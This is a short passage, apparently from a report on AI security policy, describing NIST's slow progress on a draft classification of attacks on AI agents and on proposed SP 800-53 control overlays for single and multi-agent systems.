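NIST has been slower to produce the extension most respondents asked for. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until December 18. But companies also want versions of SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on October 20, still lists the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. For now, companies have to adapt the catalogue to agents themselves.
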